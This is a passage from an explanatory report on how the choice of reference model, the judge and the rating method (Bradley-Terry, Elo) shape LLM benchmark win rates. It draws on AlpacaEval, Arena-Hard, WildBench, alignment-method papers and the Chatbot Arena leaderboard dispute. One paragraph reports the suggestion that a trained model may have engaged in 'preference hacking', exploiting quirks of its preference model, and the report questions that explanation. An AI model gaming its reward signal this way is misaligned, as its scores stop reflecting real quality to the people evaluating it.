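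The change also moved the reference from the middle of the field to near the top. Of the six models in the earlier table of cycles, only GPT-4o had a win rate above 30% against GPT-4 Turbo. The new reference made it easier to tell the strongest models apart, but harder to do so for many of the weaker ones.

### Arena-Hard's change of reference

Arena-Hard replaced its reference model before scores came as close to the ceiling as they had on the first AlpacaEval. Version 0.1 used GPT-4-0314 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, according to the *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset card. In November 2024, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score on LMArena's leaderboard with style control, at 86.4%. The June version and OpenAI's o1-preview were close to 82%. Separating two close models takes about twice as many prompts at a win rate of 86.4% as at 50%, and more than five times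 as many at GPT-4's score on the first AlpacaEval.

Graded verdicts leave the top models further below the maximum score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page converts the version 0.1 judgments for 72 models to a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects the strength of each preference. o1-mini has the highest average, 0.79, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fifth with 0.71. These averages aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores, which also adjust for style.

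Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto came out around the end of April 2025, judging by the dates on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection and in the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. It replaced the reference model, GPT-4-0314, with o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, probably because GPT-4-0314 was by then two years old. The prompts and the judge changed at the same time, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

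Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that o3-mini had the highest informative share of their 22 references, so by that measure it was a good choice. It also ranks 12th on the hard-prompt leaderboard in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. But o3 leads that leaderboard with 86.8%, so the top score is as close to the ceiling as it was on the old version in late 2024.

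The reference for creative writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is further from the strongest models. It ranks 19th, and o3 scores 92.4% against it. At that win rate, separating two close models takes about 3.6 times as many prompts as at 50%, and the creative-writing set has only 250.

### Saturation in 2026

AlpacaEval's public leaderboard doesn't show how close the newest models would come to its ceiling. According to the vendor guide *What is AlpacaEval?* from Klu, the developers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024, so it has no leading models from 2025 or 2026. On Arena-Hard v2.0, o3 scores 86.8%, and stronger models presumably score higher.

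Smaller models now have the opposite problem, because the references are too strong for them. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models that different AI agents trained from the same base model. Their scores on Arena-Hard v2 range from 1.9% to 11.2%, nine of the ten are below 6%, and three are tied at 4.9%.

The same ten models are more spread out on WildBench, probably because of its graded scores and weaker references. Their scores range from −28.7 to −7.4 on a scale of −100 to 100. The three models that tie on Arena-Hard score −13.4, −16.3 and −17.5 on WildBench, though some of those differences may be noise.

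Despite its low scores, Arena-Hard puts 38 of 42 model pairs in the same order as WildBench, excluding three tied pairs. Win rates against a very strong reference can therefore still rank models that differ widely, even when they can't separate close ones.

No single reference would suit all the models people now test on Arena-Hard. The weakest of the ten trained models in *RSI Arena* wins 1.9% of the time, and o3 wins 86.8% of the time on the published leaderboard. If these scores are comparable, a reference halfway between the two models in strength would still beat the weaker one about 95% of the time and lose to o3 about 95% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

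## Which comparisons of alignment methods reverse under another reference model?

Papers on alignment methods often report win rates against the starting model. Most trained models beat it by a wide margin, so two methods can score within a point of each other even when one clearly beats the other head to head. The published results below contain several such missed differences but few convincing reversals, and even the strongest candidates for a reversal only just pass a basic significance test.

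### Testing for a reversal

An evaluator can attribute a reversal to the reference model only if the judge, its instructions, the prompts, the scoring and the answers from the two models being compared stay the same.

A's lead against one reference and B's lead against the other must also both be too large to be sampling error. With N independent verdicts per model and no ties, the standard error of A's lead over B against a reference R is

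√([w(A, R)(1 − w(A, R)) + w(B, R)(1 − w(B, R))] / N)

A lead of about two standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level. If both models answered the same prompts, a paired test on the informative prompts is usually more precise.

If B's lead under the second reference passes this test but A's lead under the first doesn't, the comparison against the first reference may have failed to detect B's advantage. A reversal requires both leads to pass, so running two tests doesn't call for a stricter threshold, but searching through many pairs of methods does because some pairs will pass by chance.

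A head-to-head result can serve as one of the two comparisons, with A or B itself as the reference.

### RLHF and Nash-MD on summaries

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 versions of a model that summarises Reddit posts. One was the starting model, one came from RLHF and 12 came from Nash-based methods. PaLM 2 Large judged every pair on 2,000 samples, which gives each win rate a 95% margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

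Nash-MD, the paper's main method, trains a model against a mixture of its current version and the starting model. The parameter β sets the starting model's share, from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (the starting model alone). MD1 to MD6 use β values from 0.125 to 0.75. The EMA models trained against a moving average of their own past weights, and those with an asterisk use averaged weights as the final model.

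The table compares RLHF with MD1 under all 14 possible references:

| Reference | RLHF | MD1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.0% | 98.2% | RLHF by 0.8 |
| RLHF | 50.0% | 59.8% | MD1 by 9.8 |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 51.1% | 59.2% | MD1 by 8.1 |
| MD1 (β = 0.125) | 40.2% | 50.0% | MD1 by 9.8 |
| MD2 (β = 0.25) | 48.1% | 57.5% | MD1 by 9.4 |
| MD3 (β = 0.375) | 43.9% | 53.0% | MD1 by 9.1 |
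| MD4 (β = 0.5) | 49.9% | 63.1% | MD1 by 13.2 |
| MD5 (β = 0.625) | 56.4% | 63.8% | MD1 by 7.4 |
| MD6 (β = 0.75) | 71.6% | 76.2% | MD1 by 4.6 |
| Trained only against the starting model (β = 1) | 85.2% | 83.7% | RLHF by 1.5 |
| EMA1 | 53.2% | 60.9% | MD1 by 7.7 |
| EMA2 | 68.0% | 73.0% | MD1 by 5.0 |
| EMA1* | 52.3% | 60.0% | MD1 by 7.7 |
| EMA2* | 49.0% | 55.3% | MD1 by 6.3 |

MD1 leads with 12 of the references and RLHF with two. The two exceptions are also the weakest models of the 14.

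MD1's head-to-head lead over RLHF is almost nine standard errors from zero, so it is not sampling error. RLHF's lead over MD1 with the starting model as the reference is much less certain. RLHF lost to the starting model on about 20 of 2,000 samples and MD1 on about 36, a difference of only about 16 samples. This lead is about 2.15 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level for a single pair chosen in advance. But the 13 trained models form 78 pairs, and correcting for a search through all of them raises the threshold to about 3.4 standard errors. With the β = 1 model as the reference, RLHF's lead over MD1 is only 1.3 standard errors.

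The evidence is stronger that the three win rates don't fit a single scale. Under Bradley-Terry, odds against the starting model of 99 to 1 for RLHF and about 55 to 1 for MD1 imply that MD1 would beat RLHF only 36% of the time. The actual rate, 59.8%, is about 3.5 standard errors away on the log-odds scale. This mismatch is still compatible with RLHF and MD1 being equally good against the starting model. The prediction is also fragile, because random judge errors on 1% of samples would account for most of the losses to the starting model on which it is based.

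### What the rest of the matrix adds

The ranking against the starting model disagrees with the head-to-head results on 17 of the 78 pairs of trained models, and one more pair is tied. The ranking against RLHF disagrees on only three pairs, all within sampling error. RLHF is in the middle of this group, so the difference fits the earlier results on weak and middling references.

The head-to-head result is outside the margin of error in nine of the 17 disagreements. The opposite lead against the starting model is also significant when tested alone in only two of those nine, RLHF versus MD1 and MD5 versus EMA1. MD5 scores 98.2% against the starting model and EMA1 scores 97.0%, but MD5 wins only 46.8% head to head against EMA1. Chance could produce one or two such cases in a search of this size.

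These disagreements would still matter to a laboratory choosing a model. If it chose by win rate against the starting model, it would pick RLHF, which lost head to head to five of the other trained models, though three of those losses were within the margin of error. MD1 beat all 13 opponents head to head but tied for sixth in win rate against the starting model.

Cycles don't explain the disagreement between the two rankings. EMA2* beat RLHF 51.0% of the time, RLHF beat self-play 51.1%, and self-play beat EMA2* 51.2%. Each win rate is about one standard error from 50%, so the cycle could easily be noise. The only other cycle among the 364 triples involves MD4, RLHF and self-play, and its win rates are no further from 50%.

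Changing the judge removes the reversal between RLHF and MD1. When Munos and colleagues used the smaller preference model from training as the judge, MD1 had a higher win rate than RLHF against the starting model (98.6% vs. 97.5%) and a 76.9% win rate against RLHF itself. That judge isn't neutral, because the Nash-based methods, including MD1, trained on its preferences, while RLHF trained on a separate reward model.

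Munos and colleagues caution against treating the matrix as a fair comparison of RLHF and Nash-based training, partly because of this difference and partly because they did not tune every method fully. They also don't describe swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias may have affected some of PaLM 2's judgments. Both problems make it harder to say which method is better in general, but the unfairness of the comparison matters less to whether two particular models change order.

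### Training against a fixed opponent

The β = 1 model trained only to beat the starting model. If that were the best way to achieve a high win rate against the starting model, it would rank first by that measure. It came last of the 13 trained models:

| Starting model's share of the training opponent (β) | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
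| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The order in the last row is the same under every reference, because the β = 1 model ranks below every other trained model whichever of the 14 is used. The size of its deficit changes a lot, because win rates near 100% are compressed. Against the starting model, it wins 94.3% of the time and RLHF wins 99.0%, which could make the two look nearly equal. From those figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that the β = 1 model would beat RLHF 14.3% of the time, close to the observed 14.8%.

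Munos and colleagues suggest that the β = 1 model may have exploited quirks of the preference model by overfitting to this one opponent, which they call "preference hacking". Their other matrix, scored by the training judge, gives some reason to doubt this. Such overfitting should have produced a high score from that judge, but the model's win rate against the starting model was only 93.3%, again the lowest of the 13.

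Saturation during training is another possible explanation. Suppose a model's summaries already score 3 points above the starting model's on the Bradley-Terry scale, and training could raise that to 4. Its win rate against the starting model would rise from 95.3% to 98.2%, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. Against an opponent halfway between the two levels, it would rise from 37.8% to 62.2%, a gain of 24.5 percentage points. Training applies the same penalty in both cases for moving away from the starting model, so with a weak fixed opponent the remaining gain may soon be too small to justify further change. Munos and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

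A fixed opponent is also a problem when preferences are intransitive, because a model can learn to do well against that opponent and still lose to a third model. This is the theoretical reason for using an opponent that changes during training. The matrix supports using a stronger opponent, but it doesn't show that intransitivity caused the β = 1 model's poor results, since that model was weaker than the others.

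### Online IPO and Online DPO

Online DPO and Online IPO train on fresh pairs of answers from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) compared both with their own method, Nash Prox, in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Nash Prox adds a second restraint to Online IPO by keeping the model close to a moving average of its past weights.

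They applied all three methods to the same fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B and used Gemma 3 27B as the judge:

| Reference | Online DPO | Online IPO | Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Online DPO | 50.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| Online IPO | 52.8% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Nash Prox | 46.6% | 43.7% | 50.0% |

Online IPO leads Online DPO by 0.4 points against the starting model, but Online DPO leads with each of the other three references. Tiapkin and colleagues report 99.9% confidence intervals of about ±1.1 points for the two methods against the starting model, so IPO's lead is well within the noise. DPO's head-to-head win rate against IPO, with an interval of about ±1.7 points, is clearly above 50%. The data therefore don't establish a reversal, because the comparison against the starting model only failed to detect a difference that the head-to-head comparison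 found.

The intervals may be too narrow. By the paper's formula, an interval of ±1.7 points requires about 13,000 consistent verdicts, but the test set has only about 4,220 prompts, so each prompt apparently contributed several verdicts, which may not be independent. If each prompt contributed only one verdict and 40% were unusable, DPO's head-to-head lead would still be about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

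The treatment of ties matters more for the result against the starting model than for the head-to-head result. The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues dropped the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice changed with the order. Counting these as ties would reduce DPO's head-to-head win rate from 52.8% to about 51.7%, if the share was also 40% in the head-to-head comparison. Against the starting model, it would put DPO ahead of IPO if DPO's share of inconsistent comparisons were one percentage point lower than IPO's.

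The choice of reference also affected which models reached the final comparison. Tiapkin and colleagues trained each method with several settings and kept the version with the highest win rate against the starting model. This would have excluded any version of Online IPO that was slightly worse by that measure but much better against Online DPO. They tried nine combinations of settings for DPO and IPO and apparently 27 for Nash Prox, which gave them more chances to find a good version of Nash Prox.

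Nash Prox has the highest win rate against every reference in the table, and both its head-to-head wins are outside the reported intervals. Win rates against the starting model alone would have been enough to identify the best of these three models, but not to order the other two.

### Comparisons with no head-to-head result

Most readers can't check for a missed difference, because many papers report results against only one reference model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) is a recent example. It introduces two ways to choose among 64 answers from an existing model without training it further. Best-of-Nash uses a preference model to compare all the answers, then finds a mixture of them that no single answer beats more than half the time. Nash Mirror Descent approaches a similar mixture through repeated small updates, which takes less computation.

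The reference in these tests is a fixed answer from each dataset, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the judge:

| Dataset and base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, Llama 3 8B | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen3 0.6B | 50.5% | 52.0% |

Best-of-Nash leads in the first three rows and trails in the last, but the base model changed, so this isn't a reversal caused by the reference. The differences are also small for tests of 100 prompts. In the last row, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points if the verdicts were independent.

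Hosseini and colleagues designed both methods to do well against any opponent, including the one best able to beat them. A win rate against one fixed answer per prompt doesn't measure that goal directly. A head-to-head test would measure it better, but it might still need many prompts, because one answer beat all the others in 73.8% of their samples of 64 answers. Both methods should choose that answer and tie, so only about a quarter of prompts could separate them.

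### Released models on WildBench

Some comparisons between released models may also reverse across WildBench's three reference models. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a 1-point lead over the 1,024 tasks corresponds to about 20 answers each rising one 50-point step, such as from a tie to slightly better.

The clearest example is Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B Instruct. In the scores that Xu, Gaur and colleagues list, Gemini leads against GPT-4 Turbo, with −11.3 to Llama's −18.4. It trails against Claude 3 Haiku (27.2 to 30.1) and against Llama 2 70B Chat (40.1 to 45.8). The next table shows the first model's lead over the second in this pair and four others:

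| Models | GPT-4 Turbo as reference | Claude 3 Haiku as reference | Llama 2 70B Chat as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Nemotron-4 340B | +9.8 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Yi 1.5 34B, Nemotron-4 340B | +3.8 | −4.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3.1 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2 DPO, Tulu 2 DPO | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

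The published averages don't include standard errors. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 70 points across tasks, the standard error of a lead is about 3 points, or less if the two models tend to do well on the same tasks. Gemini Flash's lead over Llama would then be about 2.3 standard errors with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, and Llama's lead over Gemini Flash would be about 1.8 with Llama 2 as the reference. That is close to a convincing reversal, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because this pair is one of the most striking of 210. A paired test on the individual verdicts might show whether the reversal is real.

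In the first four rows, the order of the two models changes when either weaker reference replaces GPT-4 Turbo. This would fit the earlier coding and writing example if the first model in each pair were the specialist. Ranking the models separately on each type of task could test this explanation.

The last row compares two DPO-trained models with different base models. Its largest gap, 0.8 points, corresponds to about 16 of the 1,024 answers moving by one step. Both models score slightly above zero against Llama 2 70B Chat, so the judge rated both close to that reference. The change in order is not evidence that either model is better.

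The table in Ai2's own paper, which has slightly different scores, includes two models that change order twice. Llama 3 70B leads Claude 3 Opus by 1.4 points when the reference is GPT-4 Turbo, trails by 2.4 when it is Claude 3 Haiku, and leads by 3.9 when it is Llama 2 70B Chat. Haiku is between the other two references in strength, so a simple trend from strong to weak references wouldn't explain both reversals. Each model may have done relatively well against an older or smaller model from its own developer, but all three gaps are small enough to be noise.

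### A comparison that kept its order

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with two related methods, LN-DPO and SimPO. LN-DPO divides DPO's training signal by the length of each answer, which discourages long answers. SimPO also adjusts for length, but its objective doesn't include the starting model. The researchers trained Phi-3 Medium with each method and tested it on prompts about helpfulness and safety.

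The judge was a reward model that scored each answer separately. With the best training settings for each method, the order was the same in all the comparisons:

| Comparison | SimPO | LN-DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the dataset's preferred answers | 79.5% | 77.7% | 77.1% |
| Against the starting model | 63.7% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Head to head with DPO, ties counted as half | 51.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

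SimPO also beat LN-DPO head to head, with 52.3%. The first two rows convert the paper's relative improvements over DPO into win rates.

Two features of this experiment made a reversal less likely. The trained models beat the starting model only 61% to 64% of the time, so the win rates were not saturated. The judge also scored each answer separately, so it couldn't produce cycles on a single set of answers, although averaging over prompts can still change the order.

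The order of LN-DPO and DPO is stable but not well established, since LN-DPO's win rate in their direct comparisons was only 0.4 percentage points above its loss rate. Training settings also mattered, as DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3% when each method used settings at the 75th percentile of performance instead of its best settings. Changing the reference model wouldn't reveal this kind of difference, and Ahrabian and colleagues argue that comparing only the best version of each method hides it too.

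### Conflicts caused by the judge, scoring or prompts

Some published results look like reversals, but the choice of reference model didn't cause them. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared its method, P3O, with an online version of DPO. DPO had the higher average reward from the reward model used in training, but in direct comparisons of the two models' answers, it won only 49.5% of the time by reward and 45.4% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge.

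The first change, from a higher average reward to a win rate below 50%, comes from the scoring, because a model can raise its average with a few very high rewards while losing slightly more prompts than it wins. The gap between 49.5% and 45.4% comes from the judge, because both comparisons were head to head. Wu and colleagues suspect that DPO's larger departure from the starting model harmed its answers in ways the reward model's scores did not reflect. Using a third model as the reference would do little to settle which result is right, and an evaluator would need to know which judge agrees better with people.

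AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can disagree about the same two models for several reasons at once. Ai2's table lists results from both:

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, without length control | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 29.1% | 40.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.1% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Llama 3 70B ranks last of the three models on Arena-Hard but first on AlpacaEval without length control. Arena-Hard used GPT-4-0314 as its reference and AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama's longer answers explain the conflict better than this difference does. Controlling for length makes AlpacaEval's ranking match Arena-Hard's, even though AlpacaEval's reference, prompts and judge stay the same. However, Llama's length-controlled gap from Claude 3 Sonnet is only half a point.

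In the same table, Arena-Hard and WildBench rank GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tulu 2 DPO in opposite orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo leads on Arena-Hard, 23.3% to 15.0%. On WildBench, Tulu leads by 7.0 points against GPT-4 Turbo, 9.7 against Claude 3 Haiku and 7.4 against Llama 2 70B Chat. Tulu's lead hardly changes across three references of very different strength, so the prompts or the judge's instructions are a more likely cause of the reversal than reference strength. Running Arena-Hard's prompts with WildBench's three references would test this.

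## Do Bradley-Terry or Elo ratings remove the dependence on the reference?

When every comparison involves the same reference model, Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings give the same ranking as the win rates, so they don't remove the dependence on the reference. Comparisons between the tested models can reduce it. But unless the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ratings then depend on which pairs were compared and how often.

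### With one reference, a rating is a rescaled win rate

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the reference's score can be set to 0. If model A wins W of its N comparisons with the reference, counting a tie as half a win, the fit chooses the score s that maximises

W × ln σ(s) + (N − W) × ln(1 − σ(s))

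No other tested model appears in this expression, because A never met one. Its slope, W − N × σ(s), is zero when σ(s) equals A's win rate w = W / N. The fitted score is therefore the log-odds of the win rate:

s = ln(w / (1 − w))

Elo points multiply this score by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7. In the ten-prompt example from the start, the ratings are:

| Model | Win rate against R | Bradley-Terry score | Elo points relative to R |
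|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.85 | +147 |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | +70 |
| C | 35% | −0.62 | −108 |

The log-odds rise with the win rate, so the order can't change. The fit is also perfect, because three scores can be chosen to match three win rates. It gives A a 77-point lead over B and doesn't show that B won most of their direct comparisons. Comparisons with a single reference can't reveal intransitivity, because that requires a closed loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

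If Arena-Hard uses one reference and fits Bradley-Terry scores without extra terms, such as a length correction, converting the scores back into win rates gives the same weighted win rates that went into the fit.

The Elo scale can make a misleading lead look larger. In the experiment on summaries, RLHF's win rate against the starting model was 0.8 percentage points higher than MD1's. On the Elo scale, that lead becomes about 104 points, with a standard error of about 49. Head to head, MD1 was ahead by the equivalent of 69 points.

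### What comparisons between the tested models add

Xu and colleagues compared every pair of the three models discussed earlier, so their results can be used to check a Bradley-Terry prediction. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied, so Bradley-Terry predicts equal win rates against Claude 3 Opus. The actual win rates were 72% and 68%. Their log-odds are 0.944 and 0.754, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

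GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o depends on which of these comparisons the fit includes:

| Comparisons in the fit | GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as the only reference | 0 points |
| GPT-4o as the only reference | 0 points |
| Claude 3 Opus as the only reference | 33 points |
| All three pairs, equally often | 10 points |

The last fit predicts win rates of 51.4% for GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-4o, 69.4% for GPT-4o against Claude 3 Opus and 70.6% for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus. Each prediction is 1.4 points from the observed value, so we can now see that one score per model doesn't quite describe the data.

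This triple alone is weak evidence of intransitivity. If the verdicts on the 805 prompts were independent, the 33-point misfit would have a standard error of about 23 points, although using the same prompts for all three pairs probably makes the true standard error smaller. A round robin among more models allows many more checks. With 20 models, it provides 190 win rates to fit 19 scores, while a single reference provides only 19.

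### Ratings depend on who met whom

If Bradley-Terry holds, uneven sampling makes some ratings noisier but doesn't shift them systematically. Otherwise, it can change the ranking no matter how many verdicts the evaluator collects.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table gives the Elo ratings that an unlimited number of verdicts would produce, with the average set to 0:

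| Sampling | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A against B ten times as often as the other pairs | +30 | −30 | 0 | A, C, B |
| Only pairs that include B | +70 | 0 | −70 | A, B, C |

In the second row, C meets A and B equally often and beats A by the same margin as it loses to B, so the fit places C halfway between them. The many verdicts between A and B put A 60 points above B. A therefore ranks above C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. The third row is an ordinary comparison with B as the only reference, which is the extreme case of uneven sampling.

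An evaluator can correct for uneven sampling by giving less weight to verdicts from pairs that met more often. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models. This estimates the scores that equal sampling of all pairs would produce. In the example, each verdict between A and B would count a tenth as much, and the three-way tie would return. Weighting can't help with pairs that never met, because there are no verdicts to reweight.

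Chiang and colleagues also use standard errors that remain valid in large samples even when Bradley-Terry is false. These errors describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting score, so a narrow confidence interval doesn't mean that a single score fits the data well.

The ratings depend on which models are in the pool, even when every pair meets equally often. Suppose a developer adds a copy of B to the cycle above and keeps the sampling equal. A now usually beats two of its three opponents, and C usually loses to two of its three. The fit puts A 17 points above both copies of B and 35 points above C, although no model has changed and C still beats A 60% of the time.

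### Online Elo also depends on the order of games

Many leaderboards use "Elo" to mean Bradley-Terry scores on the chess scale. The original Elo system is a different procedure that updates the ratings after every game. If R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how fast ratings move. Chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023).

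Suppose A and B start with equal Elo ratings, K is 32, and A wins six of their ten games. If A's six wins come first, A leads by 154 points, then loses four games as the favourite and finishes 6 points behind B. If B's four wins come first, A finishes 90 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to all ten games gives A a 70-point lead in either order.

Boubdir and colleagues tested how the order of games affects Elo ratings by replaying simulated sets of 1,000 games in different random orders. When the better model's true win rate was 60% or more, the ratings were stable. When it was near 50%, ratings from a single order often didn't separate the models or ranked the worse one higher, especially with a high K. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings much more stable.

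Averaging Elo ratings over many match orders doesn't remove the effect of K. In one simulation with three models, A had a 75% chance of beating B, and B had the same chance of beating C, which corresponds to a 191-point gap in each case. Averaged over 100 orders, A's lead over B was 178 points with K at 16 but only 118 with K at 1, apparently because the ratings moved too slowly to reach their final values. When B's chance of beating C was only 51%, C was rated 19 points above B with K at 1 but 8 points below B with K at 16.

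Chatbot Arena originally used online Elo but switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that this made the ratings "significantly more stable". *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, explains that an online score never converges because each new result moves it. That is useful for rating chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between votes.

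### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no single reference, but uneven sampling and changes in the pool of models can still affect its ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's policies had made its rankings unreliable. They combined data from several sources, covering two million votes and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, and they disclose that it had submitted models to the leaderboard.

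**Sampling.** On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, the site's name for comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. Correcting the bias in the cycle example still requires reweighting, whatever the reason for the uneven sampling.

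Singh and colleagues and Arena give similar figures for how much of the data went to open models. Singh and colleagues' total is 38.6% when it includes models with downloadable weights, and Arena's is 40.9%. The 8.8% figure that Arena objected to covers only fully open-source models.

**Retired models.** Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its votes on older prompts while users' prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%.

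They simulated the effect with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, raising B and C and lowering A and D. B's record against D still reflected mostly the first type of task, whereas an even mix would have given B a 55% win rate against D. Giving old votes more weight wouldn't fix this, because those votes would still be based on the older prompts.

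If two groups of models never meet, Bradley-Terry can't place them on a common scale, however many battles are recorded. The fit also fails if one group wins every battle against the other, because widening the estimated gap between them always improves the fit. In a second simulation, seven models played 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the true order when all pairs could meet, but misplaced four of the models when most pairs could not. The simulated results followed the Bradley-Terry model, so intransitivity didn't cause the error. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models from Arena could create groups that never meet, but they don't show that this has happened.

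Companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Their estimates of the benefit are inconsistent. The summary of their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. With normally distributed scores, a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 requires about 27. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar gain for equally good variants. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points,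 so the best of 50 such variants would score about 14 points too high on average.

The dispute is therefore partly about how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with overlapping confidence intervals. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, again with overlapping intervals. If variants differ in quality, choosing the best one produces a real improvement, at least for Arena's voters, as Arena argues. But a company that can test only one version can't make that choice. Reweighting votes can't correct this advantage, because the advantage comes from choosing which score to publish.

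Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, doesn't represent its human votes.

The 112% figure also depends on the reference model. Under Bradley-Terry, the same improvement would be a relative gain of about 20% against a reference 400 Elo points weaker than Llama, and about 204% against one 400 points stronger. In Elo, it would be about 204 points against any reference. So if Bradley-Terry holds, ratings remove one kind of reference dependence, the effect of the reference on the size of a reported improvement.

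### Arena's current method

Arena has since changed some of these practices. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, an improved scheme introduced on 23 July 2025 weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until the model collects enough new votes.

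Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several private variants. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments. An April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of sampling new and leading models more often.

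The policy states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased regardless of the sampling probabilities. This claim is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the ratings equal sampling would produce and every pair has enough votes. The ratings would still depend on the pool of models and on when each model received its votes.

Arena also uses the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for some known biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier answers had an advantage. Arena added a term for each effect to keep these effects from distorting the models' scores.

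Such terms can also matter with language-model judges. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added each judge's position bias to a Bradley-Terry fit on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions. This changed the top model from Claude v1 to GPT-4, which was also first in the human votes. These corrections only address biases that the evaluator has already identified, so they don't remove intransitivity from other causes.

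### Measuring the cyclic part

Hodge decomposition separates the part of the results that fits a single scale from the part that doesn't. Write m(A, B) for the log-odds of A's win rate against B. When every pair has a win rate, the decomposition splits each value into two parts:

m(A, B) = s(A) − s(B) + c(A, B)

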